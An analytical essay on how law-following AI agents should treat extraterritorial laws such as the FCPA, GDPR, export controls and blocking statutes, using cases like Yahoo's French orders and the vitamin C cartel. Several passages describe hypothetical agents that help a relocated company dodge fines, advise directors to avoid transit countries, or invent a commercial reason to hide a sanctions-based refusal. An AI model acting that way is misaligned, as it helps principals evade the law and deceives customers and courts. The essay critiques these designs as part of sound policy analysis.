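Their main argument for using law at all is that legislatures make it through a legitimate public process, whereas companies write their AI policies in private. That argument is weaker for extraterritorial law, which binds people who had no vote on it. A Japanese airline has no vote in European Parliament elections, and the Malaysian company has no representative in Congress. A fair reply for antitrust law and the GDPR is that the people those laws protect did have a vote, and the foreign company chose to deal with them or collect their data. The Malaysian company made no such choice about Americans when it bought Chinese chips for use at home. Premise 2 is therefore easier to justify for antitrust law and the GDPR than for export controls on foreign-made goods.

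### An AI with no nationality

The usual way to judge an AI's conduct is to imagine a human doing the same thing. Kolt and colleagues propose an AI that follows the rules that would apply if it were human, whether or not those rules legally bind it. California's law on frontier AI models and New York's RAISE Act similarly refer to conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

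Requiring an AI to act as if it were human works for fraud or theft, because those laws bind nearly everyone. But under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the same email from Jakarta can be a crime when an American sends it and no crime when an Indonesian does. The requirement therefore also has to specify which nationality the AI should assume.

While the principal is an American company, the AI's nationality hardly matters, because the Act usually covers a company's foreign agents too. The problem appears once the principal has moved abroad. There are several ways to give the AI a nationality, and each has a flaw:

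- The developer's nationality would make a Californian model an American wherever anyone used it. A company that wanted to pay bribes would choose a model from elsewhere.
- The deployer's nationality would change whenever the company reincorporated.
- Registration could give each AI a home country. Hernandez Delgado points out that Spain already treats investment funds and communities of apartment owners as entities that have a tax number and assets and can be fined, although they are not legal persons. She suggests that AI agents could become a new type. An AI would then have a registry much as a ship has a flag, but many shipowners register in Panama or Liberia for the lighter rules, and AI owners could do the same.

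A simpler approach is to ask which laws bind the principal. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow two rules from agency law. An agent need obey only lawful instructions, and its authority generally covers only what the principal may lawfully do. On this view, the AI refuses to help its principal break a law that binds the principal, so it needs no nationality of its own.

The table compares the approaches for a bribe to a foreign water ministry. It leaves out every law except the FCPA.

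| Who gives the order | AI treated as an American | AI treated as a foreigner abroad | AI that refuses to assist violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager of Halden while it is still a Texas-based company | Refuses | Refuses if a call, email or payment to or from the US furthers the bribe | Refuses |
| An American director of Halden after its move to Singapore | Refuses | Unclear, because it may count as the director's own agent | Refuses |
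| A Singaporean manager of Halden after its move | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| The same manager, for a bribe that Halden's Houston subsidiary will pay | Refuses | Helps, unless it counts as the subsidiary's agent | Refuses, if the duty covers violations by anyone |

The last row resembles the Hoskins case. A duty that covered only violations by the person giving the order would allow the AI to help, because the FCPA does not bind the Singaporean manager. A duty that covered anyone's violation would forbid this help, but it would make the AI stricter than the Second Circuit was with Lawrence Hoskins.

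The duty not to assist also has a gap. Suppose Halden of Singapore employs an American sales director, then dismisses her and gives her work to an AI. She would have had to refuse to arrange the bribe because the Act bound her personally. The AI takes its orders from Singaporeans, so arranging the bribe would not assist a violation. Halden has escaped a law based on nationality by automating the job of the person it bound, without relocating anything. O'Keefe and colleagues call it manifestly unjust for an AI to owe fewer duties than a human in an analogous position, as the AI does here.

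The gap matters little for bribery, because the law of the ministry's own country forbids the payment. Other rules based on nationality have no matching local law. In October 2022 the United States restricted what American citizens, residents and companies may do to support advanced chip factories in China. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. If a Chinese factory replaced an American engineer with an AI, there might be no American left for the rule to bind. An American developer that ran the AI on its own servers would still be bound, and its service could count as forbidden support. If the factory instead ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers, no American company would be providing that service.

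A legislature could remove the problem by imposing duties directly on AI agents, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. It would then have to decide which of the world's agents those duties covered.

### If only criminal law counts

Suppose a developer built an agent that followed only criminal law, but followed every country's criminal law by its own terms.

| Law | Is a breach a crime? | What the agent would do |
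|---|---|---|
| American antitrust law | Yes, for price-fixing | Refuse to join the cartel |
| EU competition law | No, though some member states have their own offences | Usually help |
| The GDPR | Mostly no | Usually help |
| The FCPA's ban on bribery | Yes | Refuse |
| American export controls | Only if the breach is wilful | Depends on how the developer treats intent |

For the GDPR and EU competition law, relocation makes no difference, because the agent would build the same database of Spaniards for a company in Madrid as for one in Singapore. National criminal law covers some of the same conduct, but unevenly. Germany, for example, treats bid rigging as a crime but punishes ordinary price-fixing between competitors only with administrative fines.

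Export controls are the difficult case. A wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can fine a company without proving that it meant to break the rules. Seagate settled a civil case over its sales to Huawei, and an agent that followed only criminal law and interpreted the rule as Seagate did would have shipped the hard drives.

The answer changes if the developer ignores the mental element of an offence. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest doing this for offences that require intent, because people disagree about whether an AI can have any. Their example is an American offence of making false written statements to obtain property. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property cannot commit that offence, whatever its state of mind. Similarly, an agent that never ships goods without a required licence cannot breach export controls,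 so the distinction between wilful and innocent breaches no longer matters. The agent still has to interpret the rules correctly, which Seagate failed to do.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contains a rule to "comply with applicable laws". O'Keefe and colleagues quote the February 2025 version, which adds that models must not engage in illegal activity, including by producing illegal content or "directly taking illegal actions". The quoted wording does not specify which laws are applicable. The word "directly" also makes it unclear whether the rule covers the cases that matter most for relocation, in which the principal breaks the law and the model only drafts the payment schedule or cleans the data.

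The Model Spec's chain of command ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from companies that build on its models, and those instructions above users' requests. A company therefore should not be able to override the legal rule. It can still tell the model that the business is in Singapore and serves customers there, and the model may rely on that alone to decide which laws apply.

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, included a principle to prefer the response least associated with planning or engaging in illegal activity. According to Kolt and colleagues, it also drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the revised version does not. The constitution published in January 2026 relies more on judgment. In it, Anthropic expects Claude to follow relevant laws as a conscientious professional would, and lists the rule of law among many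 values for the model to weigh. The short list of things Claude must never do includes helping to make biological weapons, but it has no general ban on breaking the law. The document also does not appear to contain a rule for choosing between countries' laws.

Neither company's document comes close to the scope-by-scope approach, and outsiders can't easily find out what happens in practice. Kolt and colleagues note that details of law's role in the design of widely used systems are not public. They propose that developers should disclose these details, including which jurisdiction's law a system should follow, if the developer has chosen one.

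### Whether models can work it out

Even with a clear rule, the agent has to apply it correctly. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) explains why this is hard for AI that helps judges, though it does not test any models. An AI has to distinguish which court may hear a case from which country's law governs it, and use the version of the law that was in force when the events took place. It may also struggle with connecting factors such as a person's habitual residence, which judges interpret with some discretion. Dividing the work between several AI agents, so that one finds the court, another finds the law and a third checks them, does not remove the difficulty, because each still has to interpret the same open-ended terms.

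Existing tests do not measure whether a model can tell when a statute covers conduct abroad. LegalBench, a set of legal tasks from 2023, comes close with exercises on whether an American court can hear a case against a particular defendant, but those concern jurisdiction to adjudicate, which is a separate question. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly in 82.2 per cent of the LegalBench answers, but that models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Today's models are far stronger and can look statutes up, but a search helps only if the model realises which country's law to check. When a Norwegian company rents computers to a customer in Shenzhen, for example, the model would need to realise that it should look for an American export rule.

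Newer benchmarks test compliance with particular laws, such as the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, so they mostly measure whether a model follows a law that clearly applies. Kolt and colleagues call for tests of whether a system can determine the right jurisdiction, but no widely used benchmark appears to do this yet.

Such a test could take one request, such as Halden's order to pay the ministry, and change one fact at a time. Giving the sales director an American passport or restoring the New York listing can change the answer under the FCPA, and the model should take that into account. Moving the agent's servers from Singapore to Frankfurt should not change its response. If the model refuses in one place and helps in the other, its principal can choose which law the model follows by choosing where its servers are.

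## Laws that reach further than their enforcement

An AI agent may correctly conclude that a foreign law applies and that nobody can enforce it. Under premise 4, it still refuses to break the law. Extraterritorial laws test this premise harder than domestic ones, because a state can write rules for companies anywhere but can usually collect penalties only at home.

### Why states cannot collect

Courts often help people collect money that a foreign court has awarded them in a private dispute. In 2000, for example, an American appeals court reversed a judge who had refused to enforce an English order to pay $10 million in legal costs. But American courts do not enforce foreign penalties, such as fines, under a rule that the US Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). To decide whether a judgment is a penalty, a court asks whether it punishes an offence against the public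 or gives a private person a remedy, regardless of what the foreign legislature calls it. Most other countries have a similar rule.

Courts treat foreign taxes in much the same way. In 1955 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, stopped India from claiming tax from a British company in liquidation that had sold its Delhi electricity business. Courts can also refuse to enforce foreign regulatory law. In the early 1980s New Zealand tried to recover a Maori carving that had been exported without the required permit and was for sale in London. The Court of Appeal thought that English judges should not enforce another state's public law, and the House of Lords later ruled against New Zealand on a narrower ground.

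Treaties make exceptions. EU countries collect many of one another's fines, and some tax treaties provide for help with collection. A company therefore gains less by moving from France to Italy than from France to California. Victims who win ordinary damages are also more likely to collect abroad than a regulator seeking a fine, although some countries treat American triple damages as a penalty too.

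A state can ask another country to hand over a person but not a company, and the other country usually agrees only if the conduct is a crime there as well. American prosecutors accused Ian Norris, a British executive, of fixing the prices of carbon products. In 2008 the House of Lords held that price-fixing had not been a crime in Britain at the time of the alleged conduct, and Britain later extradited him only for obstructing the investigation. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, but in 2014 it sent an Italian, Romano Pisciotti, there for rigging bids for marine hose, after police had arrested him while he was changing planes in Frankfurt.

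If a company keeps money or property in the country whose law it breaks, that country can seize it without another country's help. Clearview had nothing in Europe to seize, and its fines there remain unpaid.

### Yahoo and the French orders

The Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006) concerned an American website that broke French law. Users sold Nazi memorabilia on an auction site run by Yahoo, a Californian internet company, and displaying Nazi emblems is a crime in France. The site was in English, ran on Californian servers and targeted Americans. Yahoo's French subsidiary had its own site, which followed French law, but anyone in France could also open the American one.

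On 5 April 2000 LICRA, a French association against racism, gave Yahoo eight days to stop showing Nazi objects up for auction to people in France, but it sued in Paris after five. A Jewish students' union joined the case. On 22 May the court ordered Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to reach the Nazi auctions or sites that defended Nazism or denied its crimes, and threatened a penalty of €100,000 a day.

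Yahoo said it had no technical means of complying fully, so the court appointed three experts. They found that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of its users in France, and already did so to show them advertisements in French. Two of them thought that also asking auction users to declare their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90 per cent. On 20 November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day after that.

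Yahoo abandoned its French appeal. In December it asked a federal court in California to declare the orders unenforceable in the United States, and in 2001 the judge ruled that the First Amendment barred their enforcement. Yahoo had meanwhile banned auctions of items that glorify hate groups, a decision it said was unrelated to the French case. Copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era stamps and coins stayed on sale.

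In 2006 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Yahoo's case by six votes to five. Three of the six judges in the majority thought the Californian court had no power over the French groups. The other three thought it was too early to decide, because nobody knew what more the French court would require.

Judge William Fletcher wrote for the judges who thought the case premature. Yahoo had compared the daily penalty to the sword of Damocles, and he replied that it was "exceedingly unlikely that the sword will ever fall". He relied on the rule that American courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties, not on free speech. The French court had called the payments penalties and had found a breach of the criminal code. The money would go to the state to deter offences, while the students' union had received one franc in provisional damages. The payments were penal even though private groups had brought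 the case.

If the penalty had run from February 2001 until that decision, it would have reached almost 180 million francs, or about €27 million. The French court never imposed any of it. LICRA and the students' union said they would not ask for it as long as Yahoo did not return to its "old ways", but they refused to give up the right to collect in France. French courts also tried Yahoo and its president, Timothy Koogle, on criminal charges and acquitted them.

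The American judges did not decide whether Yahoo had broken French law. Fletcher observed that, with respect to French users, Yahoo was claiming a constitutional right to violate French criminal law. An AI agent running the auctions could probably have obeyed most of the orders without affecting Americans, by hiding the items from users it could tell were in France.

### Three standards of obedience

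An AI agent could judge whether an order like this binds it in at least three ways:

- Under the *statute standard*, it asks what the best reading of the law forbids.
- Under the *court standard*, it asks how a competent court that knew the facts would rule.
- Under the *penalty standard*, it asks what its principal would actually suffer.

Yahoo's case shows how the standards differ. Read literally, the French order required Yahoo to make access from France impossible. But the Paris court had accepted compliance "in large measure" from Yahoo's French subsidiary, so under the court standard a filter that caught most French users would probably have been enough. Under the penalty standard, the agent would have considered only whether Yahoo had assets in France that the court could seize, such as its shares in the subsidiary.

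The table illustrates the difference with invented figures for the betting company that moved from country A to country B and kept taking bets from customers in A, which A forbids. The company earns €10 million from these customers, the fine is €30 million and moving costs €2 million.

| What the company does | Profit from customers in A | Chance that A collects the fine | Expected fine | Result after any moving costs |
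|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in A and stops taking the bets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in A and keeps taking them | €10 million | 90% | €27 million | −€17 million |
| Moves to B but leaves its bank accounts in A | €10 million | 50% | €15 million | −€7 million |
| Moves to B with all its money | €10 million | 5% | €1.5 million | +€6.5 million |

An agent that follows the penalty standard recommends moving to B with all the money. It also has a reason to help the company escape the law in other ways, because each percentage point it takes off the chance of collection is worth €300,000. It might suggest that the company close its last bank account in A and that the directors avoid changing planes there.

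Under the statute and court standards, the agent refuses to take the bets wherever the company is, however unlikely A is to collect a fine. It may still help the company move, since moving is legal, and it may truthfully explain that A could not collect a fine in B. These permissions don't extend to hiding money from a fine that A has already imposed, because many countries treat that as an offence in itself.

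If developers let an agent take some legal risk, "risk" has to mean the chance that the act is illegal, not the chance of punishment. The agent might be justified in taking the bets if there is only a 10 per cent chance that A's courts would find them illegal, but not just because A has only a 5 per cent chance of collecting the fine. Lawyers who advise companies often use "risk" for both, so a model trained on their advice could easily confuse the two.

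### The bad man and the very bad man

The penalty standard is close to the outlook of Oliver Wendell Holmes's bad man. In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Holmes also recalled a remark that Germans would revolt if the price of a glass of beer rose by two cents. He said that a statute imposing such a rise "would be empty words" because nobody could enforce it. An agent that followed the statute standard would still obey it.

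Scholars disagree about how far Holmes took the bad man's side. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that later readers distorted Holmes's lecture, *The Path of the Law*, by reading their own theories into it. In the lecture, Holmes denied being cynical and called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life".

The lecture also contains the idea behind the court standard, Holmes's theory that the law consists of predictions of what courts will do. *The Descending Trail* (Alschuler, 1997) lists this theory separately from the bad man. The two ideas lead to much the same advice as long as the court that rules against someone can also make them pay, but they can lead to opposite advice once a company has moved its money abroad.

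O'Keefe and colleagues cite Luban's distinction between the bad man and a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay the fine and obstructs attempts to collect it. They think an AI henchman is closer to the very bad man. The betting company behaves like the very bad man when it moves its money to B.

### Which court to predict

An agent that relied only on its own interpretation of the law might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues see an advantage in having it predict how a court would rule instead, because that ties its decisions to a human authority. But they would not let it count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Such steps might change the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. Moving money out of a court's reach is the same kind of step, because it affects whether the company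 pays, not whether it broke the law.

Their discussion assumes American courts. After the company relocates, the agent must first decide which country's court rulings to predict. A court in B would not punish anyone for breaking A's betting ban. If the agent predicted the rulings of B's courts, the company could escape the ban by moving, and the court standard would be no stricter than the penalty standard.

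O'Keefe and colleagues mention a practice that suggests a better answer. When an American federal court must apply state law on a question the state's own courts have not settled, it predicts how the state's highest court would decide. An agent could similarly predict how A's highest court would interpret A's law, and how the EU's Court of Justice would interpret the GDPR. The Ninth Circuit judges who found Yahoo's case premature reasoned similarly, saying that only the French court could authoritatively decide whether Yahoo had complied. The agent should also assume that the company appears before the court and that the court has the evidence. Otherwise the company could improve its prospects by keeping its documents in B.

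Predicting how the right country's courts would rule can still be difficult. A federal judge in Chicago declined to follow the Second Circuit's ruling in the Hoskins bribery case, so an agent's prediction could depend on which American court it had in mind. Some rules rarely reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues say this of many rules that bind the US government, and companies such as Seagate usually settle export control cases. For these rules, the agent has to rely on the regulator's interpretation or its own. Lawfare's proceedings also mention research finding that judges often deliberately leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions, which makes those opinions less useful for training a model to predict how judges will rule.

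### When a government stops enforcing a law

Sometimes a government chooses not to act against an offender within its reach, as the United States did in many cases during its 2025 pause in bribery enforcement. American law is fairly clear that this does not change the statute. In 1950 a cafeteria in Washington refused to serve Mary Church Terrell, a civil rights campaigner, because she was black. Laws from 1872 and 1873 forbade such refusals, but the authorities had not enforced them for decades. In the resulting case, *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a government's failure to enforce a law does not repeal it.

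An agent that followed the statute standard would have served Terrell, while one that followed the penalty standard would have turned her away because nobody had enforced the laws in living memory.

A promise not to prosecute is similar to a pardon in advance, so O'Keefe and colleagues' reasoning about pardons suggests that an agent should ignore it. An official statement that the conduct is legal is different, because a court might excuse a company that relied on it. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a Pennsylvania company accused of polluting a river could argue that the responsible agency's regulations had misled it into thinking the discharge was lawful. An agent that followed the court standard could therefore take such a statement into account.

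An agent had much better reason to rely on the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier advice about renting out computing power than on the 2025 bribery guidelines, because the guidelines did not declare any bribe legal.

### The perfect-enforcement objection

Most countries have old statutes that officials don't enforce but nobody has repealed. An agent that obeyed every law in force would revive them all, including many much less admirable than the one that protected Terrell.

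New laws raise a similar problem. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some broad rules because they are easy to draft and administer. Neither the drafters nor the enforcers expect to apply these rules in full. Exact obedience to them would hold people to a stricter standard than anyone intended.

Scholars at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI discussed this as a form of perfect enforcement. According to Lawfare's proceedings, people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. The proceedings cite a speed camera in Zurich that the city removed after it had produced millions in fines. They also warn that automated monitoring of GDPR compliance could lead to strict enforcement of rules that are now rarely enforced, even where legislators never intended it.

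In January 2022 a Munich court awarded a man €100 because a website had sent his IP address to Google by loading fonts from Google's servers. Website owners across Germany then received letters demanding about €170 each for the same breach. Software can find such sites quickly, which made it worthwhile to send letters about a breach that no regulator would have pursued.

Foreigners have more to lose from exact obedience to a country's laws than people who live there. Unlike drivers in Zurich, a foreign company cannot complain to politicians who need its votes. Its main protection is often the restraint of officials, such as American prosecutors who consult a foreign government before charging a cartel.

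Suppose a gardening forum in Peru tracks its members with cookies, shows them ads based on what they read, and has 40 members in Spain. On a broad reading, the GDPR applies because the forum monitors people in the EU. The Spanish regulator would almost certainly never pursue it. But if the owner used a law-following agent to run the site, the agent might insist on appointing an EU representative or block the members in Spain. Agents could do the same on thousands of small sites, applying the laws of dozens of countries.

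Exact obedience could also prevent courts from correcting a law's reach. The Second Circuit narrowed the bribery statute because Lawrence Hoskins had acted and then fought the charges. If every agent refused to do whatever prosecutors claimed was illegal, such cases would become rare. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Companies cannot always get a court to rule in advance either, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed Yahoo's attempt to do so.

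### Replies to the objection

Some of the restraint is already part of the law. In *Empagran*, the Supreme Court used comity to interpret the 1982 antitrust statute, so an agent that reads the statute as judges do will apply the same limit. Lawfare's proceedings discuss whether an agent should be a textualist, who follows a law's wording, or a purposivist, who follows its aim. A purposivist agent could decide that the GDPR was not meant for a forum with 40 Spanish members, but it could also more easily reason its way around a law its principal disliked.

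Governments could also put their informal restraint into writing. The US export rules already contain percentage limits and exemptions for allies. A European regulator could publish a minimum number of users below which foreign sites need not worry about its rules. If AI agents obeyed the law exactly, officials would have more reason to publish such limits. But the lack of limits would mostly burden foreigners, so legislators would feel little pressure at home.

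The objection also barely helps a principal that relocates to break the law. A regulator that ignores the Peruvian forum has decided that it is not worth pursuing, whereas the regulators that fined Clearview wanted it to pay. A developer could therefore have the agent ask whether the authorities would act against the same conduct if the company were within their reach. Under this test, the forum could carry on, but the betting company could not take bets from customers in A.

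One weakness of the test is that during the 2025 pause, an agent could have concluded that American officials would tolerate some bribes even by companies within their reach. Developers could limit the test to minor breaches and exclude the conduct a law was mainly meant to stop. That line is fairly easy to draw for bribery and price-fixing, since no legislature intended to allow even small amounts of either. It is much harder for the GDPR and export controls, which cover a great deal of ordinary business. For those laws, developers would be deciding which foreign companies to leave alone, which public officials now decide.

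## When two countries' laws conflict

The betting company that moved to country B was safe there from A's fines, but B's law did not require it to take bets from customers in A. Suppose B then passes a blocking statute, a law that forbids people to comply with another country's extraterritorial law. An agent that refuses the bets because of A's ban could now put the company in breach of B's law. The company can therefore argue, to its agent and perhaps to A's judges, that B's law requires it to take the bets.

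### True conflicts and compulsion

Two laws truly conflict when one commands what the other forbids, so nobody can obey both. The London reinsurers in *Hartford Fire* faced no such conflict, because British law permitted what American law forbade. Most differences between countries' laws are like this, and a law-following agent can comply with both laws by obeying the stricter one.

When a foreign government compels conduct that American law forbids, American courts may accept the compulsion as a defence. In a 1970 case, Interamerican accused oil producers of refusing to sell it Venezuelan crude. The producers answered that Venezuela had forbidden the sales, and a federal judge in Delaware held that this was a complete defence. Approval or encouragement from a government is not enough. American antitrust officials also expect the government to have threatened severe penalties, and they normally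 accept the defence only for conduct within that government's own territory.

A company has a weaker excuse for breaking one country's law if it moved so that another country's law would compel the breach. In 1958 the US Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a Swiss company's suit to recover property the United States had seized during the Second World War. A judge had dismissed the suit because the company did not hand over a Swiss bank's records, whose release the Swiss authorities had forbidden. The Supreme Court found that the company had tried in good faith to obtain the records, but it left open the US government's argument that the company had deliberately courted the legal obstacle.

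American judges also discount foreign prohibitions that are rarely enforced. A 1980 French law forbids people to hand over commercial documents for use in foreign lawsuits, but the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American courts may order their production. French prosecutors have hardly ever used the law. An agent that applied the statute standard from the previous section would treat the French ban as binding, even though American judges give it little weight.

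### The vitamin C case

In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers in federal court in Brooklyn, accusing them of fixing export prices. The makers did not deny coordinating prices but said that Chinese law required it.

China's Ministry of Commerce supported the vitamin C makers in a written submission, the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. It said that exporters had to agree on prices through a chamber of commerce that the ministry supervised, and that customs officers would clear only contracts that the chamber had stamped. The trial judge was not convinced, because some of the chamber's documents described the coordination as voluntary and China had told the World Trade Organization that it stopped managing vitamin C exports in 2002. In 2013 a jury found against the makers, and the judgment came to about $147 million after the damages were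 tripled.

The Second Circuit set the judgment aside in 2016. It held that when a foreign government appears in court and offers a reasonable reading of its own law, American judges must accept it.

In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, a court owes the foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. Judges should consider, among other things, how clear and well supported the statement is and whether it is consistent with the government's past statements. Howe (2018), in *Opinion analysis*, notes that the justices did not decide whether Chinese law had required the price-fixing. They sent the case back so the lower court could weigh the evidence the trial judge had relied on.

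The Second Circuit ruled for the makers again in August 2021, this time by two votes to one. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021) explains that the majority found a true conflict because Chinese law required the price-fixing, then weighed the other comity factors and dismissed the claims. The buyers lost after 16 years, although American customers had paid the fixed prices.

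JD Supra's *Had Enough Vitamin C?* calls the ruling a potential shield for foreign companies. *Divined Comity*, a law review article, criticises it on legal and policy grounds and proposes that courts ask the executive branch whether a true conflict exists. Officials know more than judges about how a foreign government behaves, but they might sacrifice the buyers' interests to protect a trade negotiation.

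The ruling weakens premise 1 for antitrust law. Even when the buyers remain in America, a cartel may escape American damages claims if its members operate in a state that orders them to fix export prices. An agent that predicted how the Second Circuit would rule might help them do so. It would first have to establish that the state gave the order, which American judges disagreed about for more than a decade.

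### The European blocking statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996, after the United States passed laws penalising foreign companies for certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the American laws listed in its annex. It also bars EU courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover losses caused by them. The European Commission can authorise a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage it. In 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, the EU updated the list to cover the renewed American sanctions.

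The United States has had a similar law since the 1970s. It forbids American companies to cooperate with foreign boycotts that the US government does not support, mainly the Arab League's boycott of Israel.

*Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021) shows how the European statute works in a private dispute. Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. The company ended the bank's contracts early in November 2018, days after the American sanctions returned. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank asked the German courts to declare the termination invalid, and they referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

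The Court held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons if national law allows it. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with the sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a court can annul the termination, unless that would burden the company out of proportion to the statute's aims. The court should consider how much the company stood to lose and whether it had asked the Commission for authorisation.

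Under this ruling, a company's reason for refusing can decide whether the refusal is legal. An honest AI agent that recorded "declined because of US sanctions" would give the customer the evidence it needs to challenge the refusal. If the agent invented a commercial reason instead, it would deceive the customer and possibly a court.

The statute has not kept European companies in Iran. The French oil company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project in 2018, and many others left too. For most of them, losing the American market would have been far worse than any penalty under the European statute.

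### China's blocking rules

In January 2021, China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules that let it forbid compliance with a particular foreign measure. In June 2021, the legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out foreign sanctions that discriminate against them.

China's commerce ministry issued its first order under its blocking rules on 2 May 2026, forbidding compliance with US sanctions imposed on five Chinese refineries for allegedly buying Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China. Companies can ask the ministry for an exemption, but those that break the order risk a warning, a fine and a lawsuit.

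Some companies are already suing under the same principles. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), a Chinese state-controlled company, Haiyue, sent about $40 million through two American banks to a Hong Kong oil trader, but the payments never arrived. The United States later imposed sanctions on the trader, and the banks said they had frozen the money or released it to the American authorities. Haiyue is now suing the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the money. The courts have accepted the cases but not decided them.

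In April 2026 China's government added a broader regulation, Decree 835, which covers any foreign measure that the justice ministry identifies as improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. The ministry has used it twice, both times against EU investigations into foreign subsidies. One involved Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the other involved JD.com, an online retailer that wanted to buy the German chain Ceconomy. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026) notes that the JD.com announcement does not dispute the EU's power to review the takeover. The announcement forbids helping with demands for "extensive and unnecessary" information from China, but does not specify which demands those are.

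The decree lets the ministry issue orders to named companies and put foreigners on a "Malicious Entity List", which can lead to frozen assets and a ban on trade with China. CMS had found no public use of either power by the time of its article. But China has punished foreign organisations in other ways. In August 2026 it barred six American entities from dealing with anyone in China for assisting American sanctions over Xinjiang, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

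White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026) warns that a foreign company may no longer be able to justify ending a Chinese contract by citing a foreign law that China has identified as improper. Chinese citizens and companies can apply for permission to comply with such a law, but there is no public example of how the justice ministry handles these applications.

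A principal that moved to China today would be legally required to disobey only a few foreign measures. China has not formally blocked American antitrust law, the GDPR or the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Export controls come closer to creating a conflict. After the American warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry said anyone helping to carry out the American measure might violate the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The Malaysian company's agent could therefore face American objections if it installed the chips and Chinese objections if it refused.

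### Rare earths and foreign-made goods

China has also copied the American technique of controlling goods made in other countries. It processes most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, chips and weapons. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship certain foreign-made products between other countries. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), the rule covered a product if more than 0.1 per cent of it was Chinese material, or if its maker had used Chinese technology for mining or processing rare earths.

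These tests resemble the American content rule and the foreign direct product rule, but the content limit is far lower. If a Japanese company sold a German carmaker a $1,000 magnet containing $5 of controlled Chinese metal, the Chinese share would be 0.5 per cent and the company would need a Chinese licence. The usual American limit is 25 per cent, which is 50 times that share.

The ministry would normally have refused licences for military users, for companies on its control lists and for those companies' affiliates. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) compares the inclusion of affiliates to the American Affiliates Rule.

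The licence requirement for foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended it in November under the trade truce with the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licensing rules for seven rare earths exported from China remain in force.

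VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has separately paused its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. The ban on exports to American military users continues. A law-following agent may therefore arrange the magnet sale without a Chinese licence for now, but would have to check again in January.

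### What an agent could do under contradictory commands

Suppose Hengli, one of the five refineries, asks the Shanghai subsidiary of a Singaporean bank to send $2 million to a supplier in Brazil. Dollar payments usually pass through New York, where American sanctions prohibit banks from processing this one. If the subsidiary's AI agent sends the payment, the subsidiary may break American law by causing a New York bank to handle it. If the agent refuses because of the sanctions, the subsidiary breaks the Chinese order.

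The table compares four rules the agent could follow, and how each would affect the betting company after B has passed its blocking statute.

| Rule for the agent | Hengli's payment | What the betting company gains by moving to B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to break either law | Does not go out, so the subsidiary risks a Chinese penalty | Nothing, because the agent still refuses the bets |
| Follow the law of the place of performance | Goes out if that place is Shanghai, but not if it is New York | Permission to take the bets, if taking them counts as an act in B |
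| Weigh the two states' interests | Uncertain | A stronger argument for each employee and office it moves |
| Refer the decision to a human | Depends on who the human is | Permission, if its own manager decides |

An agent that refuses to act is still complying with American law, so refusal does not resolve the conflict. Whenever one law forbids an act and another requires it, refusing obeys the first and breaks the second. A policy of refusing makes relocation useless to a principal that wants to escape a ban, but it exposes companies with a genuine business in China to penalties there. It also lets any government stop an agent's work abroad by forbidding it.

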